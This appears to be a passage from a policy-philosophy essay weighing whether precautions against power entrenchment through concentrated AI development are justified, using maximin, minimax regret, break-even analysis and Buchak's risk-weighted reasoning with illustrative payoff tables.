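Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health, and he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He notes that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay. Later economic gains would not compensate those whom AI could have saved.

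In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person lives 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, provided it doesn't kill everyone. Developing it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42. When waiting makes AI safer, a short wait is usually best in the model. For example, if the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the best wait under his formula is about two and a half years.

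The −1/c function does not remove this objection. Bostrom cites work by Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who found that as societies get richer, extra consumption quickly loses value but extra years of life do not. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from faster AI development. The last point is awkward for anyone who borrows maximin from Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst off.

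His numbers make a short delay look more harmful than it is, however. The model uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people is less than 1 percent a year. At that rate, the average person has about a 1.5 percent chance of dying during a two-year delay, though the chance is far higher at 85 than at 25. Many people have accepted greater risks to defend their country's freedom.

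The 97 percent figure is also hard to accept because Bostrom says it can stand for the share of people who die, so the model would justify killing nearly everyone to give the rest 1,400 years. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would reject such gambles if asked, and that a solid majority of the world should consent before anybody builds superintelligence. That argument applies to delay as well, since the people who would die waiting have not consented either. But it is still a strong reason not to let a small group decide for everyone.

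Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper, and Haggstrom also objects to this. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts future people equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The same reasoning applies to entrenchment if permanent rule by a few would be about as bad for the future as extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive today has much less reason to wait.

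Most precautions against entrenchment would delay medicine by far less than two years. Keeping companies separate, for example, still lets all of them work on cures. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI will likely speed up mathematics more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. A six-week audit of a model may therefore make little difference to when patients receive a drug. But if AI removed those bottlenecks, each week of delay could lead to over a million deaths.

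Bostrom draws no policy conclusions from his models, but his rough advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely. An audit for hidden loyalties could be done during that pause. He warns that a pause could itself concentrate power, for example if it exempted military projects and so moved AI out of public view.

### Miracles

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) makes the broader objection that new technologies may offer "miracles", extraordinarily good outcomes with a low or unknown probability, which may be the counterpart of worst cases. If societies should take entrenchment seriously without knowing how likely it is, the unknown probability of a cure for ageing is hardly a reason to ignore it. A rule that ranked options only by their best outcome would favour a single project whatever its dangers, just as maximin favours dispersal whatever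 is lost by it.

Forgone wealth may be a small loss partly because extra consumption benefits people less as they get richer. If utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, losing half of today's consumption is as bad as gaining unlimited wealth would be good. People who already have enough therefore have good reason to care more about a disaster than about an equally unlikely fortune. This argument does not justify forgoing advances that save lives, and it does not apply to people who have too little now.

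A miracle also counts against dispersal only if it depends on concentration. If three developers are as likely as one to find a cure, the hope of a cure is no reason to merge them. If a medical calculation needed every chip in the country, the developers could lend their chips for that job and take them back afterwards. The objection is strongest when only a permanent single project could produce the miracle, because dispersal would then lose it for good, and the usual reply that a missed gain can still arrive later would fail.

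### Rich people without power

People who lost political power to an entrenched group might still live very well. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, advanced AI could produce enough to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. If the economy grew to fifty times its present size, a ruler who gave the public a tenth of it would make them five times as rich as today.

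The ruler would not have to give people anything, though. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. People with neither wages nor votes would depend on the ruler's generosity, and he could cut off the income or medicine of anyone who criticised him. Abundance under concentrated power is therefore possible but not guaranteed, and under maximin only the worst outcome counts.

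Suppose a ruler could guarantee that people would be five times as rich as today under a dictatorship, while in a free society they would be four times as rich. If only income counts, the dictatorship gives higher utility under either utility function, so anyone who prefers the free society must value freedom separately. How much utility they give up for it depends on the function's curvature. The extra income is worth 0.22 a year with logarithmic utility and only 0.05 with −1/c. If −1/c is closer to the truth, then as people grow richer, they sacrifice less utility by forgoing extra income to stay free, and it becomes harder to compensate them with money for losing their freedom.

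Many people already lack the freedom to choose their rulers, so entrenchment would not take it from them. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Some of them might reasonably prefer to be rich under their current rulers, but entrenchment would end their chance of ever removing those rulers.

Medicine makes the comparison much harder. A person who would never trade her vote for five times her income might trade it for another thousand years of life, and a utility function for income can't be used to decide whether she should. If a precaution delayed life-extending medicine by two years, most people would not have to choose, because they would live to have both the medicine and their vote. People who died during the delay would have neither the medicine nor the free society that the precaution was meant to protect.

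## Whether the losses together defeat the precautionary case

A government's decision about who controls advanced AI affects how well the government collects taxes, how it fares against a rival, how easily a terrorist can get help from AI and how soon patients receive new medicines. To judge that decision, we therefore have to weigh the four losses together.

### One table for four losses

Suppose the government can concentrate AI in a single project, disperse it without safeguards, or disperse it with safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties, vetted access to dangerous abilities and strong protection against theft. It does not know which of four situations it is in. The first is a quiet world, where nobody tries to seize power and no enemy poses a serious threat. In the second, whoever held a single project would use it to entrench himself. In the third, a rival power is about to surge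 ahead, and in the fourth, AI makes mass murder easy. The numbers below are illustrative, and 0 stands for life as it is today.

| | Quiet world | Holder would entrench himself | Rival surges | Mass misuse is easy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 10 | −100 | 5 | 5 | −100 |
| Disperse without safeguards | 8 | −10 | −40 | −90 | −90 |
| Disperse with safeguards | 8 | 5 | −20 | −15 | −20 |

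Dispersal loses 2 points in the quiet world through lost state capacity and lost economic gains. Lost security accounts for the gap between 5 and −20 when a rival surges, and lost protection against misuse accounts for the gap between 5 and −15. Maximin selects dispersal with safeguards because its worst case, −20, is less bad than the worst case of any other option.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice in a given situation, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. If a rival surges, for example, concentration yields 5 and safeguarded dispersal yields −20, so the regret of safeguarded dispersal is 25.

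| | Quiet world | Holder would entrench himself | Rival surges | Mass misuse is easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 0 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| Disperse without safeguards | 2 | 15 | 45 | 95 | 95 |
| Disperse with safeguards | 2 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 25 |

Under both rules, safeguarded dispersal does best by a wide margin, and dispersal without safeguards does only slightly better than concentration. So in this example the safeguards matter far more than the number of developers.

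### Changing the numbers

| Change to the payoffs | Maximin selects | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Safeguarded dispersal | Safeguarded dispersal |
| Concentration brings 50 in the quiet world | Safeguarded dispersal | Safeguarded dispersal |
| Concentration brings 120 in the quiet world | Safeguarded dispersal | Concentration |
| Both kinds of dispersal bring −110 if a rival surges | Concentration | Concentration |
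| All three options bring −110 if a rival surges | No preference | Safeguarded dispersal |

A larger gain from concentration never changes the choice under maximin, which would reject concentration even if it brought a million in the quiet world. This is why the rule needs the care-little-for-gains condition.

Minimax regret does take the gain into account, but only a large gain changes the result. The rule favors concentration only when concentration's payoff in the quiet world is above 113, because dispersal then falls short by more than 105. On this scale, a gain of 113 is larger than the harm of permanent rule by a small group.

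A countervailing catastrophe overturns the case for precaution more readily than a forgone gain does. If both kinds of dispersal bring −110 when a rival surges, both rules select concentration, and any value below −100 would have the same result. The catastrophe therefore needs to be only slightly worse than entrenchment, as a pandemic that killed billions could be. It can also be much less likely than a coup, because neither rule uses likelihoods.

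The last row of the table limits this result. A catastrophe counts against dispersal only if concentration would have prevented it. If a merged project would also have lost to the surging rival, the loss is not a reason against keeping the developers separate.

### If people do care about the gains

If people care a great deal about what concentration could bring, the condition fails and maximin loses its justification, but that alone does not make concentration the right choice. Sunstein compares the cases Rawls had in mind to a "negative freeroll", a bet in which you can lose but cannot win anything you really want. Nobody should take such a bet. When the prize is attractive, taking the bet might be sensible or reckless, and people need another way to decide.

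Rawls thought his three conditions for using maximin worked best in combination, which suggests that they can hold to different degrees. If the odds are completely unknown and the worst outcome is permanent dictatorship, maximin might still deserve some weight even when people care moderately about the gains. But Rawls gave no way to calculate how much. A person who wants to refuse a gain of 2 and a person who wants to refuse a gain of 50 could both appeal to his remark, so it cannot settle a dispute about a precaution that gives up large gains.

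### Minimax regret as a replacement

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret to maximin as a precautionary rule because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Economists have since used minimax regret for real policy problems. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies it to cutting emissions.

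Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, worked out a simple version in which a climate policy costs C and climate change would cause a loss of L. The policy may turn out to be necessary and effective, necessary but ineffective, or unnecessary. People who adopt it regret at most the wasted C. People who reject it regret at most L − C, which is their regret if the policy would have worked. Adopting the policy therefore has the smaller maximum regret if L is more than twice C. By this rule, a precaution that would prevent a harm of 100 is worth adopting at any cost below 50, which is much more than "little".

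Clarke shows that maximin fails as a basis for precaution when the policy might not work. The worst outcome is to pay for a climate policy and suffer the climate damage as well, so anyone who looks only at worst cases should do nothing. The same problem arises with AI if we add a fifth situation to the first table, in which a ruler entrenches himself whatever anyone does. Concentration and unguarded dispersal each bring −100, while safeguarded dispersal brings −101 because the safeguards have their own burden of 1 point. Under maximin, people should now reject the safeguards to avoid losing that point. Minimax regret still favors safeguarded dispersal, because choosing it brings only 1 point of regret in this situation, while choosing otherwise could bring 105 in another. Since nobody can promise that audits will catch every hidden loyalty, minimax regret is a better basis for precaution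 than maximin.

Minimax regret has drawbacks of its own. Maximin requires people only to rank the outcomes, while minimax regret requires them to subtract the value of one from another. Someone who believes that freedom and money do not belong on one scale cannot do the subtraction. Hansson also replied to Chisholm and Clarke that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so a rule that sometimes accepts a worse worst case is not precautionary. In his example of the dying lake, minimax regret selects the treatment that maximin rejects, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. Hansson may be right about what "precaution" means, but that doesn't settle which rule a government should follow.

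A more serious drawback is that adding a bad option can change the choice among the others. Suppose the options included a crash programme with no outside supervision, which would bring 150 in the quiet world, −200 if its head wanted to entrench himself, and 5 otherwise. Its largest regret is 205, so the rule rejects it. But the best result available in the quiet world is now 150, so the largest regret is 140 for concentration and 142 for safeguarded dispersal, and the rule selects concentration. If the government drops the crash programme, the rule selects safeguarded dispersal again. This violates what Stewart calls contraction consistency, the requirement that an acceptable option stay acceptable when other options are removed. An official who wanted a national project could get it selected by adding a reckless proposal to the agenda.

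These calculations also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a catch-all situation for them and weights it by how seriously the chooser takes it. If we set entrenchment aside completely, concentration is better than safeguarded dispersal in every situation on the list, by at most 25 points. But suppose surprises could make concentration 60 points worse than dispersal, and the chooser gives them half weight. They then count for 30 points, which is more than 25, so the cautious choice is still dispersal. This works only if concentration is more exposed to bad surprises than dispersal. A supporter of a single project would say that a world with many powerful AI systems is harder to predict.

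### Break-even analysis

Regulators who know the range of possible benefits sometimes don't need to know the probabilities within it. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and will bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Since even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, the rule should go ahead. By the same reasoning, regulators should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings at least $600 million in benefits.

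The method fails when the range is too wide. Sunstein's example is a technology with benefits of $900 million and various exceptionally serious harms to which nobody can assign probabilities. Precaution against entrenchment is a similar case, because its benefit could be enormous, or zero if nobody was going to seize power.

Whether precaution is better on average depends on how likely entrenchment is. In the table, safeguarded dispersal is 105 points better than concentration if the holder would entrench himself, and 2, 25 or 20 points worse otherwise. If a rival surge and easy misuse each have a 10 percent chance, safeguarded dispersal is better on average when the chance of an entrenching holder is above about 6 percent. If they each have a 25 percent chance, that threshold rises to about 11 percent.

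The gain from concentration matters much more here than under the earlier rules. The quiet world is the most likely situation in these examples, so even a modest gain there has a large effect. If concentration brought 30 in the quiet world instead of 10, and the other threats stayed at 10 percent, the chance of entrenchment would have to be about 17 percent to justify precaution.

Nobody can say with confidence whether the true chance is above or below such a figure. But if it is below 5 percent, safeguarded dispersal fails this test in all three examples, and its defenders would have to argue that bad outcomes deserve more weight than an average gives them.

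### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak makes such an argument. She holds that reasonable people can agree on the value and probability of every outcome and still differ in how much weight they give the worse ones. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes a calculation that starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In an ordinary average, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well, but a risk-avoidant person uses a smaller one. In one example, Buchak raises the probability to the power of 2.5, so a 95 percent chance counts as about 88 percent.

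Buchak imagines an industrious climate policy that gives future people a 5 percent chance of −10,000 and otherwise gives them 500. A precautionary policy reduces the chance of −10,000 to 1 percent but otherwise gives them 0. The industrious policy has the better average, −25 against −100. With the risk-avoidant weights, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, so the precautionary policy is clearly better.

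We can apply the same method to AI if we assume a 3 percent chance of an entrenching holder, a 5 percent chance of a rival surge, and a 5 percent chance of easy misuse.

| | Ordinary average | Risk-avoidant value |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Disperse with safeguards | 5.4 | 1.9 |

A government that cared only about averages would concentrate AI, and a risk-avoidant one would disperse it with safeguards. But the margin is small enough that even the risk-avoidant government would choose concentration if it brought 12 instead of 10 in the quiet world. Buchak regards this sensitivity to how much precaution gives up as an advantage over maximin, which she thinks is too cautious to be reasonable.

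Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This would give a government reason to be risk-avoidant even when many of its citizens are not. For example, you need your passengers' permission to drive them in a car with broken seat belts, but you don't need it to make them late by fixing the belts first. Buchak admits she cannot explain this asymmetry, though it fits how people judge one another. Most of the people who would live under an entrenched regime have not been born, so we cannot ask whether they would accept the risk.

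Buchak's argument is less decisive for AI than for the climate. In her model, the precautionary policy makes present and future people worse off by the same modest amount, and the disaster falls mainly on future people. Concentrated AI might bring great benefits as well as terrible harms. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy could bring both, with present people enjoying the benefits and future people bearing the harms.

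In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is that we don't know the odds and should therefore assume they are unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve more attention even if we do know the odds. She thinks the second is the better foundation for precaution. If she is right, the case against concentrating AI could still hold if we learned the odds, but a big enough gain could defeat it.

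### Proportionate precaution

A government that wants to avoid formulas might turn to a principle from the philosopher David Resnik, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of taking reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Among other things, a reasonable measure is effective, proportionate to the threat and worth the losses it causes. Whistleblower protection easily meets this standard, while a ban on all military AI probably doesn't. The principle is sound, but it doesn't specify how large a loss is proportionate to the threat of permanent dictatorship, which is the point in dispute.

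The idea is difficult to make precise. Stefánsson proves that a rule that ignores small differences in the danger of catastrophe leads to inconsistent preferences if it also allows trade-offs with ordinary goods. For example, a government might ignore any increase of less than half a percentage point in the chance of entrenchment. It could then approve ten mergers one after another, each adding 0.4 points and bringing some benefit, although it would have rejected the full 4-point increase at once.

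Ignoring dangers below a fixed threshold avoids that inconsistency but creates another problem. Ten ministries might each run an AI programme with a 0.9 percent chance of leading to entrenchment, just below a threshold of 1 percent. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one programme leads to entrenchment is almost 9 percent. Stefánsson concludes that under such a rule a planner would have to assess all policies together, which is not feasible. Governments can still try to be proportionate, but somebody should keep track of the total danger.

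A government also has to divide its money among several possible catastrophes. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) defends a version of precaution that ranks avoiding catastrophe above ordinary goods but can still recommend spending on both. It also derives the best way to divide resources among catastrophic risks under various assumptions. This answers the complaint that precaution is no help when several catastrophes require the same resources, though a government would still need some idea of how much each measure reduces each danger.

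### The best case for concentration

The strongest argument that the losses defeat precaution is that dispersal would not keep people free. One can make this argument while accepting that free people should refuse to trade their liberties for a higher income. A rival that pulled ahead could impose permanent rule, and no domestic audit or safeguard would bind it. A terrorist with a good enough AI system could kill more people than most dictators have. If either outcome is worse than −100 and a single project would have prevented it, both maximin and minimax regret favour concentration.

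A supporter of concentration can also object that the table unfairly compares safeguarded dispersal with unsafeguarded concentration. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes measures that could reduce the dangers of a government project. Suppose courts, legislators and allies could supervise a single project so well that it brought 9 in the quiet world, −15 if its head wanted to entrench himself, and 3 in the other two situations. Its worst case would be −15 and its largest regret 20. It would then rank above safeguarded dispersal under both rules.

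This argument is stronger where forgoing gains keeps people below an acceptable minimum. If a single project really would help those people sooner, their losses should be counted among the catastrophes.

### The best case for precaution

Defenders of precaution can reply that concentration would not reliably prevent these disasters. A merger might not lengthen a country's lead, and foreign companies would keep publishing open models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advanced AI brings several independent dangers, which can arise long after somebody first builds it. Even a country that won the race might prevent misuse for years and then suffer it after the technology or its institutions had changed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* itself warns that a project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.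 The payoff of 5 for concentration when a rival surges may therefore be too high.

The supervised project is attractive only if the supervision lasts. The supervisors would have to restrain an organisation that has better AI than they do and perhaps controls the army's AI as well. If the head of the project evaded them, the payoff would return to −100 and both rules would again favour safeguarded dispersal. Separate developers can also fail, by colluding for example, but a conspirator would have to win over or deceive several organisations with powerful systems of their own. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having even a small number of projects could relieve much of the worry about a single one, although three projects might still hold a great deal of power.

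A government can also choose which precautions to take. It can adopt those that sacrifice little, such as giving defenders early access to dangerous capabilities and protecting several companies from spies, without banning large projects or disarming its soldiers. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable biological weapons and cyberattacks, but objects to letting a few companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems. *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) warns that concentration could be the default path, but says people and legislators can still choose how to trade off efficiency, safety and individual autonomy. If they choose dispersal and a rival pulls ahead, they may still be able to merge their developers, whereas people living under an entrenched ruler could not reverse their choice.

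### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can agree that entrenchment would be intolerable, that its probability is unknown and that AI's benefits could be large. They disagree about the third premise of the precautionary argument, that people can accept the worst outcome of dispersed and checked control. A defender of precaution thinks that if a rival surges, a country with several good developers would suffer a serious setback but remain free (−20 in the table). Her opponent thinks the country would be conquered (−110) and that a single project would have saved it.

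To judge whether these losses defeat the case for precaution, it would help to know whether merging developers lengthens a lead, whether a short lead can become decisive once AI speeds up research, and whether hospitals and armies can prepare in the months before dangerous abilities spread. Better estimates of economic growth would help little. The answers could differ between countries. A small democracy that cannot build leading AI systems may depend on an ally's lead for its security, and would have reason to worry both about the ally falling behind and about who controls the ally's AI.
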